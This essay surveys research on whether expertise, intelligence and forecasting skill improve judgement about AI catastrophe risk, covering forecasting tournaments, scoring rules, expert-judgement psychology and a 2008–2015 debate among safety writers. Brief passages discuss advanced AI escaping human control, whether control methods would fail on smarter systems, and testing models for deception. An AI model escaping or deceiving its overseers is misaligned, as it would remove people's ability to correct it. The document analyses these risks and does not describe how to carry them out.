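# How expertise and cognitive ability relate to judgement about AI risk

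## The question, and how a judgement about AI risk can be checked

Research on expertise and AI risk asks whether more intelligent or more knowledgeable people are better at recognising the dangers of artificial intelligence, and whether they then develop it more safely. It draws on the psychology of expert judgement, studies of forecasting and surveys of AI researchers. These questions are hard to answer mainly because able, well-informed people disagree enormously. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that a group of specialists worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics, most of them generalists with outstanding forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The study defined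 it as extinction, or a collapse that held world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The worried specialists knew the research on how AI could go wrong, while most of the sceptics had shown, on questions with known answers, that they judged uncertain events unusually well. The two numbers cannot show whose ability should count, because the researchers chose the groups for their disagreement, and several of the worried specialists also had strong public forecasting records.

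### Kinds of ability

Technical expertise is skill in building or studying AI systems, usually judged by a person's publications or work in the field. Safety expertise is knowledge of the arguments and research on how AI systems could cause severe harm. A person can have a lot of one and very little of the other. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggested after an earlier tournament in 2022 that some of its "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms and had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction.

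Forecasting skill is easier to measure. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at predicting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The group with the most accurate probabilities won, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They are usually generalists and may know little about AI. One of the sceptics in the 2024 study, answering a question on the price of computing power, warned the others about "operating completely outside of my area of expertise".

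Cognitive ability is what intelligence tests measure, such as reasoning and learning speed. It helps people acquire knowledge faster, but a brilliant chemist who has never read anything about AI safety has no expertise in it. Rationality means forming beliefs in proportion to the evidence and acting in line with one's goals. Intelligence tests measure it only in part, and someone with a very high score may still be too uncritical of evidence for a favourite view. So whether "the experts are worried" is true can depend on which of these abilities "experts" refers to.

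### Four outcomes

Ability might also help a person with some tasks but not others, such as predicting AI progress, recognising danger in it, and acting on that recognition. Beyond the individual, the question is whether safety work (research that makes AI systems do what people intend without severe harm) is catching up with capability work (research that makes them able to do more).

Suppose three engineers at an AI company in 2022 correctly predict that AI will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Anna thinks such systems are no more dangerous than calculators. Ben expects a later system to escape human control, but keeps building stronger models because a rival would build them anyway. Carla shares Ben's fear and moves to safety work, where her team solves six problems a year while the company's new models create ten. If hiring cleverer people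 then doubles the output of both the safety and the capability staff, the company will solve twelve problems a year and create twenty, so the yearly shortfall will grow from four to eight.

In the 2024 study, the sceptics and the worried group expected similar AI progress by 2100 but disagreed about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, asked both groups how likely it was that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by that date. The sceptics' median answer was 90% and the worried group's was 88%. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

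### Calibration and the Brier score

A standard way to find out who makes good ordinary forecasts is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some writers use a version that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles all these figures.

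Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score, where lower is better, is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

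Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance will occur. Calibration is only part of accuracy. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A colleague who says 80% on half the mornings and 20% on the rest, and is right about those frequencies, is equally well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.16.

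These checks require many questions. A single score of 0.64 doesn't prove bad judgement, since one in five of a good forecaster's 80% predictions should fail.

### Why extinction forecasts resist scoring

A forecast of extinction by 2100 cannot be scored for decades, and if extinction occurs, nobody will be left to score it. Under the wider definition in the 2024 study, confirming a collapse would take a million years.

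If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that would be only weak evidence for the 0.12% forecast over the 20% forecast. The lower forecast would have a far better Brier score, but people who said 20% also said that survival was four times as likely as catastrophe. An observer who initially found the two forecasts equally credible should then favour the lower one by 0.9988 to 0.80, which raises confidence in it from 50% to about 56%.

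Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters could not prove themselves on other rare events either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports the true probabilities, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and on those questions their expected Brier scores differ by no more than 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the more accurate forecaster score better.

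That number is too high for a real contest, because it assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and the same assumptions give roughly 80,000 questions. The US intelligence tournaments posed only hundreds.

A different scoring rule helps a little. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends scoring forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a rare event occurs, a forecaster who said 1% and one who said one in a million get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. This difference appears only if the event occurs, so the rule doesn't help with forecasts of extinction.

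### What can stand in for a score

The most obvious substitute is a person's accuracy on earlier questions. It shows how well they handle evidence on questions whose answers are now known, and it can expose someone who has been confidently wrong about AI for years. Hickman, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), defends numerical forecasts partly because they let others track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about future milestones, but they object to treating it as evidence about extinction. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections claimed without evidence that aliens would land within a year, that record would not make the claim more credible.

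There is little evidence on how far forecasting skill carries over to long-run questions. Most of what researchers know about it comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tested this directly, using 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so trusting only the most accurate participants would not have led a reader to any particular estimate of that risk.

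To link near-term events more closely to long-term risk, Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters in advance how their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would change if some earlier event happened. They score a question about such an event by the gap between the average estimates under its two possible answers, divided by the spread of opinion under each. A question about whether AI will pass a demanding software engineering test by 2030 might score well, while one about who will win the baseball World Series would score about zero. Observers can later check whether the event happened and whether forecasters changed their estimates as they had said they would, but not whether the event really had anything to do with the catastrophe.

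Another possible check is the quality of the argument behind a judgement. A reader can examine whether the premises are true, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the probabilities are consistent. For example, someone who thinks war is less likely within the next three years than within the next year has made an error that can be seen before the outcome is known. But a valid argument may start from a false premise, and, as Karger and colleagues point out, people can be right for the wrong reasons or have a good theory and still be wrong.

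They also suggest testing explanations by measuring whether readers forecast better after reading them. When an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 50% to 80%, the reader's Brier score improves by 0.21 if the event happens and worsens by 0.39 if it doesn't. This separates helpful arguments from merely persuasive ones, but only on questions that resolve. For extinction, we can only read the reasons and judge them ourselves. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

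The remaining check is agreement among informed people. Karger and colleagues favour reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of proven forecasters each try to predict the other team's median answer. The teams get their results within days, even on a question about 2100. In earlier work on questions that did resolve, forecasts made this way were often as accurate as those made by asking about the events directly. This kind of agreement can filter out carelessness and personal quirks, but it can't correct an error that everyone shares, and the method's inventors say that convergence doesn't guarantee truth. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a tournament has published its medians, later forecasters can start from those numbers, and the range of opinion will narrow without anyone having learned anything.

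### Greater concern and better judgement

None of these substitutes reveals the true level of risk, and without knowing it nobody can treat either worry or calm as a sign of insight. Under the Brier rule, the 20% forecast from the 2024 study is better than the sceptics' forecast only if the true chance of catastrophe is above about 10%, the midpoint between the two. A survey which found that the most knowledgeable people worry most would not show whether the true chance is above that midpoint.

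Self-selection could also explain such a finding. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the belief that AI can change the world draws people into AI research, and that colleagues then reinforce it. In that case, the concern came before the expertise. They think risk estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, but they set aside the reasons for underestimation because they hold that those who want restrictive policies carry the burden of proof. Who must justify a policy has no bearing on how large the risk is.

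A single probability also may not show how little the forecaster knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star, but anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have one. A 25% forecast of AI catastrophe could likewise come from someone with substantial evidence on both sides, or from someone who is 99.6% ignorant and whose remaining 0.4% is split into 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.3% against. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

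Forecasters can give a low probability and still be concerned. Some scholars want scoring rules that penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because complacency would do much more harm. Karger and colleagues oppose this, arguing that forecasters should report what they believe and policymakers should weigh the stakes afterwards. Many of the sceptics in the 2024 study already separated probability from stakes. They considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one told the researchers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

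## Before the AI surveys: what psychology found about experts and intelligent people

Psychologists compared experts with amateurs, and both with simple formulas, long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. The best-known study is Philip Tetlock's, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. The typical participant had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

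For each question, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, the outcomes might be that a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives a total of about 28,000 predictions, while *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives 82,361 forecasts. The larger total probably counts the probability given to each outcome as a separate forecast.

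The average expert did slightly better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Experts did barely better than well-informed non-experts, if at all. Statistical models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters explained about 20%, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book's figures on the blog Overcoming Bias.

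Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did much worse than the experts. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that knowledge improves political forecasts up to roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that a doctorate or a Nobel Prize adds very little beyond that.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock then looked for what separated the better experts from the worse ones. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of the book, he concludes that how experts think matters far more than what they believe. He borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea and are very sure of themselves, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and often change their minds.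 The foxes did somewhat better than random guessing and the hedgehogs did worse. Hedgehogs were less accurate inside their own specialism than outside it.

Part of the difference lay in how they reacted to being wrong. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have shifted their view after a surprise, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. Many hedgehogs excused their failures by saying that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that they had erred on the side of caution. Someone who predicted an AI disaster by a date that has passed can use the same excuses, and so can someone who predicted that AI progress would stall.

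The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock was too hard on the experts. The questions were difficult, and the three fixed answers kept random guessers from making absurd forecasts, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. This weakens the comparison with guessing but not the one with simple extrapolation, because Tetlock tested the extrapolation formulas on the same questions.

When foxes considered detailed scenarios, they overestimated probabilities more than other experts did. This matters for AI risk because people often argue about it by describing scenarios. Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, then asked again with the possibilities split into many detailed stories about elections, referendums and recessions. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 for foxes. After the experts scaled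 their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. An open-minded person who reads a dozen vivid accounts of how AI could go wrong may overestimate the total risk in the same way.

### When intuition can be trusted

Tetlock's experts did badly, but experts in some other fields, such as chess grandmasters, are clearly better than laypeople at what they do. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why expert judgement is good in some fields and poor in others. Klein had long admired experts. He had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, and his colleagues had interviewed nurses who noticed infections in newborn babies before blood tests detected them. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors in judgement, including his own. As a young army psychologist he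 had felt sure that he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but his assessments turned out to predict almost nothing.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both saw skilled intuition as recognition, in which the expert notices something familiar from earlier cases and recalls the answer. This works only if the environment contains cues that reliably go with certain outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, but picking individual stocks does not, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class as stock-picking. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

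Near-term questions about AI capability partly meet these conditions. A researcher who trains models finds out within days or weeks whether a change worked, and can repeat this hundreds of times in a career. A forecast that a system will pass a certain programming test by next June can be clearly judged right or wrong by then. But the regularities may not last, since a new training method can make last year's experience misleading.

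An AI catastrophe meets neither condition. No one has watched many civilisations build superhuman AI and seen which survived, so no one has had the chance to learn which signs matter. Researchers can get feedback on parts of the argument, for example by testing whether a model will deceive its users. This feedback teaches them how models behave, but not how often such behaviour ends in disaster.

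Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. With AI, feedback could be falsely reassuring. If models become dangerous only above some level of ability, ten releases without a disaster are little evidence that the eleventh will be safe.

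Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and find it hard to tell where their skill ends. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. An engineer may be superb at making models faster but have no special skill in judging how those models will affect the world. Confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it.

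These findings concern intuition. They give no reason to trust a famous researcher's gut feeling about extinction, whether calm or alarmed, but they don't refute an explicit argument, which readers can check step by step. Formulas often do at least as well as human judges. In a review of 136 studies cited by Kahneman and Klein, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, they won in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. But a formula needs a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome, and catastrophes provide nothing to extrapolate from. Test scores for AI systems come closer to meeting those requirements, so extrapolating them may well beat expert opinion about next year's models.

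### What predicted accuracy in the intelligence tournaments

The US intelligence tournaments gave forecasters the feedback that Tetlock's experts had mostly lacked. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 forecasters over two years and 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could see their scores as each one closed. They took tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge before each season.

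Forecasting turned out to be a real and lasting skill. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. (The original figures are negative, because lower Brier scores are better.)

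| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often the forecaster updated a prediction | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 is modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen forecasters would be more accurate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link would probably be stronger in the general population, because everyone in the tournament had a degree, and they scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

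The link between intelligence and accuracy also weakened with practice. Scores on a pattern-recognition test correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. Practice and feedback may let less intelligent forecasters catch up, at least within this able group.

Updating appears to be the most important habit, partly because people who revise their forecasts later have information that wasn't available at the start. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other relationships remained strong. The evidence for training and teamwork is firmer in one respect, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

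The tournament gave less support to Tetlock's earlier finding about foxes. Forecasters rated themselves on a scale from fox to hedgehog, and the rating did not significantly predict their accuracy. A single self-rating is a crude measure, so the earlier finding may still be right, but it is less secure than its fame suggests. Political knowledge did help. For example, one question in 2011 asked whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September. Headlines reported that most members were in favour, but someone who knew the UN would also know that a vote can be delayed in many ways.

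*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) describes the best forecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". They had ability to begin with, and a forecasting tournament gave them motivation, practice and capable teammates.

### Intelligence and myside bias

Intelligence seems to help less when people care which answer is right, as they do about abortion, their own drinking or the value of their life's work. Few people who bet on a Taiwanese election for a tournament care that much. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what one already believes. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), a research review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, found that the size of this bias had very little relation to intelligence.

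In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Of these students, 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that Germany was considering a ban on an American car, the Ford Explorer, with the same record, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was just as large among students with above-average test scores as among the rest. In another study, the researchers found myside bias on 15 different issues. Drinkers, for example, were less willing to acknowledge the health risks of alcohol. The bias was no smaller among the more able students on any of the 15 issues.

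The participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the public does, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit of intelligence. Ability did help when the instructions told people to set their beliefs aside. For example, people with higher scores are better at judging whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows logically from two premises, one of them false, when researchers clearly tell them to treat both as true. Intelligent people can apparently set their opinions aside, but they are no more likely than others to do so without being told.

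A paper by West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, the belief that one is less biased than other people. More able participants had a slightly larger blind spot, although on most of the tasks they were no less biased than others. A magazine article in 2012 wrongly claimed the paper showed that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, corrected it by pointing out that the paper itself says most biases are weaker in people of higher ability.

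The later evidence on this is mixed. In two experiments with 1,057 people, *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found a small correlation of 0.20 between cognitive ability and the blind spot in both. An earlier study by Scopelliti and colleagues found no link. Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is a real failure of self-knowledge. The questionnaires describe a bias as something people in general show, then ask how much the average person shows it, so people who give a high rating may just be agreeing with the researchers.

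### Numeracy and polarisation

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, made the stronger claim that people skilled with numbers use that skill to defend their side. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients without the cream got better and 21 got worse. Patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse (25%, against 16% of the others), but the cream looks effective because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

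Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it contradicted it, compared with 25 points for the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans' views on climate change. People who knew more science and were better with numbers were no more worried overall, but they were more divided along cultural lines.

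The experimental result has not replicated reliably. Ballarini and Sloman failed to reproduce it in 2017, and Kahan and Peters responded with a new sample in which the effect appeared again. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, found that people reasoned better when the answer suited them, but did not find clear evidence that this gap was larger among more numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

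The survey pattern has more support. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more polarised about stem cells, evolution and climate change, but not about nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which had not become tribal issues in the same way. Surveys of this kind can't show that motivated reasoning is the cause. Well-read people on each side may have read different things, and it is reasonable for them to look harder for a mistake in a result that contradicts everything they have read.

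Together with the myside studies, this suggests that cognitive ability does little to protect people from bias on matters they care about. The evidence that cognitive ability makes them more biased is weak.

### Experts and the public on technological risk

Other research asked whether experts judge dangerous technologies better than the public does. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth.

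*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) argued that experts and the public were partly answering different questions, though many people had taken the gap between their rankings as proof that the public was ignorant. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. Ordinary people also knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they ranked it first because they were thinking about how bad an accident could be and how new and uncontrollable the technology seemed. The same confusion can arise with AI, since a person may think both that the harm so far is small and that the worst case is terrible.

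In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) examined nine studies and found little evidence that experts judged risks more accurately than the public, or even that expertise explained why the two groups' judgements differed. The early studies were weak, and in later ones the experts also differed from the public in sex, age, education and other traits that influence how people perceive risk. Experts may still be better judges of risk. For some hazards, such as common diseases, good death statistics exist, and a specialist who knows them will have an advantage. For rare disasters, researchers had no true answer with which to compare either group's judgements.

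Experts' views of a risk also differ by field and employer. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed American scientists about nuclear waste and found that life scientists saw more danger in it than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Scientists at universities saw more danger than scientists who worked as business consultants or in private laboratories. The survey can't show whether working for industry makes people play down a risk or whether people who already think the risk is small are more willing to work there.

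### What to expect about AI

These findings suggest that ability and knowledge should help most with predicting AI progress over the next year or two. Technical experts get regular feedback on such predictions, and generalist forecasters have done well on questions that look about that far ahead. Simple extrapolation may still be more accurate than either group. A generalist who knows little about AI should improve quickly by reading up on it, but further reading should help less.

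Forecasts of catastrophe should depend less on ability. Neither technical experts nor superforecasters have had feedback on anything similar, so equally able people could easily still disagree widely after long discussion. An engineer with shares in an AI company also has reasons to find the danger small, while a researcher whose career is in AI safety has reasons to find it large. The evidence on myside bias suggests that high intelligence would not protect either of them from this bias, though this is an extrapolation because the experiments tested students' opinions and party loyalties rather than professional ones. None of these studies measured whether people who judge a danger correctly behave more safely.

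In the syllogism experiments, intelligent people reasoned with less bias when told to put their own view aside. This suggests that a laboratory could try asking its researchers to grade the design of a safety test before they learn whether their own model passed.

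## 2008 to 2015: would smarter people and able leaders handle AI safely?

Between 2008 and 2015, a small circle of writers debated whether intelligence and ability would be enough to get humanity safely through the arrival of very capable AI. Many had links to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that works on AI safety. They had almost no data about advanced AI, so they relied on psychology, history and argument.

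### Biases and the clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of MIRI, applied the psychology of human error to dangers that could destroy civilisation in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He expected experts on such dangers to be overconfident. In one study he describes, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been below 1%, though engineers with similar training may well make the same mistake.

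He also warned that detailed stories can seem more likely than they are. At a forecasting congress, some analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and they gave a higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Reassuring stories can mislead in the same way. Someone may feel safe because they expect a UN commission to develop a dangerous technology first, stop it from spreading and then build a defence against it, but they are safe only if every part of that plan works.

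Yudkowsky used his own past judgements as examples. He had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, an estimate he now called "complete gibberish". He had also felt no anxiety about AI while he expected it to bring greater benefits than any other technology, and he began to worry only after working through the problems in detail. He cited experiments in which good news about a technology's benefits made people think it less risky, even though the news had no bearing on the risk.

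Yudkowsky's best-known warning is that people who have learned this psychology can use it to dismiss any argument they dislike while never applying it to their own views. His essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* describes a man who said that experiments had shown experts to be unreliable, and then made a complicated forecast of his own. Yudkowsky told him about clever people who use their skill only against opposing views. The next time they disagreed, the man accused Yudkowsky of being one of them, without pointing to any flaw in what he had said.

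As support, Yudkowsky cites a study by Taber and Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and those who knew more about politics were more biased. The study measured political knowledge, and the evidence that intelligence has the same effect is weak. Yudkowsky acknowledges that no one had run experiments on how people think about existential risks.

To guard against the misuse of psychology, he recommended finding the factual mistakes in an argument before speculating about why someone believes it. He also wanted the team assessing a possible physics disaster to include a physicist who understands both the equations and how risk assessments go wrong. He doubted that a psychologist who couldn't read the equations could check the work of physicists who knew nothing about bias. For AI, this would mean that the same person needs both technical and safety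 expertise.

### An argument for hope

Few political or business leaders have either kind of expertise. Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Will the world’s elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, asked whether they would manage the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts by people who were already worried. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, doubted it, but he set out the case for optimism anyway. He credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman and noted that Shulman might not agree with the details. It runs roughly as follows:

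1. If visible signals come before AI, leaders will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals will probably come before AI.
3. So leaders will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, the creation of AI will go fine.

Muehlhauser supports the first step by noting that governments have dealt with the risk from asteroids and spend heavily on climate change. Selfish people also have a stronger reason to prevent an AI disaster, because it could kill them and their families. The second step rests on the history of the field, in which new ideas usually need years of incremental work and performance in areas such as vision, speech and games has mostly improved smoothly. For the last step, he suggests that leaders could find good advice with simple rules, such as listening to Nobel laureates, and that early AI systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones.

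Muehlhauser objected to each of the three premises. He argued that leaders often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, with climate change and the 2008 financial crisis among his examples. He thought the chance of AI arriving without visible signals was more than 10%. He also expected the safety measures to be inadequate even if leaders took them.

Three steps can each be likely even though all three together are unlikely. If there is a 90% chance of visible signals, a 70% chance that leaders then act and a 60% chance that their measures are good enough, the whole sequence has a 38% chance of happening. The remaining 62% is not the probability of disaster, because AI might turn out to be safe without special measures.

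The phrase "visible signals" is also ambiguous. One reader asked whether the signals were already there, since machines were better than people at many tasks. Another took it to mean signals of danger. Progress in AI since 2013 has been very visible, so the second step has held up well if it refers to capability. But the first step works only if leaders see danger in that progress, and people who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree enormously about the danger.

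Some readers also doubted that self-interest would help as much as the argument suggests. A company that slows down takes the whole loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit, as with climate change. One of these readers recalled a discussion at MIRI about whether people change their behaviour as soon as they hear that something might kill them. At the end, a colleague raised a possible counterexample by asking another how he had decided to ride motorcycles.

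### Are powerful people more rational?

Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic. Muehlhauser quotes him in a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), which collects opinions from both sides. Sinick claimed that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that this tendency would grow stronger. He also thought the most rational people were the most likely to notice AI risk and work to prevent it. As evidence that humanity handles danger better than one might expect, he pointed out that only two nuclear weapons had ever been used in war, although more than 10,000 existed.

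Sinick meant that people would respond to the risk about as well as anyone could hope, not that the risk was low. In his example, they might correctly conclude that building an AI would almost certainly cause extinction, adopt policies to prevent it, and still fail at some point in the next 10,000 years.

When other readers questioned the link between power and rationality, Sinick replied that rationality is "systematized winning" and that efficient markets leave less and less to luck. One reader objected that this may simply define winners as rational. If so, the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to think that winners understand AI. Sinick accepted that his claim wasn't obvious and promised to try to find evidence. Another reader suggested that politicians gain from sincerely believing the foolish things they have to say to win power.

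Nobody in the debate had measured how rational leaders are. The psychological research offers Sinick little support, since intelligence hardly reduced myside bias and the famous experts Tetlock studied forecast slightly worse than the obscure ones. Running a ministry or a large company may well take good judgement, but leaders get feedback on budgets and elections that they can't get on extinction.

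The nuclear record is hard to interpret too. Readers mentioned false alarms and near misses, which suggest that luck played a part in avoiding nuclear war. Some added that if a nuclear war had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to discuss it, so anyone looking back will find that humanity survived. Another reader answered that even an all-out war would probably have killed less than half of the world's population, leaving billions of people to notice it.

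### Incentives and races

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, saw reason for hope even without unusually rational leaders, because he expected AI developers to have strong commercial reasons to keep their systems under control. For example, a company whose warehouse robot moves boxes quickly but sometimes throws them will probably earn more by stopping the throwing than by making the robot faster. Christiano thought that the worse the available methods of control were, the stronger this incentive would become. He also expected each new control problem to be only a little harder than the last, with only slightly worse consequences for failure, so developers could learn as they went. In the same document, he described ways this could go wrong.

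The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that this kind of learning would fail when it mattered most. People can control an AI that is no cleverer than they are with rewards and punishments, trade or the law. These methods might not work on a much cleverer AI, which would have to share human values. In his view, years of success with the simpler methods would give leaders a false sense of security. They would invest more in capability and less in the harder kind of safety research, and by the time they saw their mistake, it would be too late even for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He argued that the remaining problems were philosophical and that humanity didn't have enough identifiable philosophical talent to solve them quickly.

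Wei Dai and Christiano could agree about almost everything that happens before AI surpasses people. They disagree about whether the experience gained by then will still be useful afterwards, so a smooth record before then would fit both views.

The economist James Miller worried about competition. In his book *Singularity Rising*, he imagines that the United States and China can each develop superhuman AI slowly and safely or quickly and dangerously. The United States may hurry whatever China does, either to win or to avoid losing. Both would prefer an agreement to go slowly, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Other researchers later built formal models of such races.

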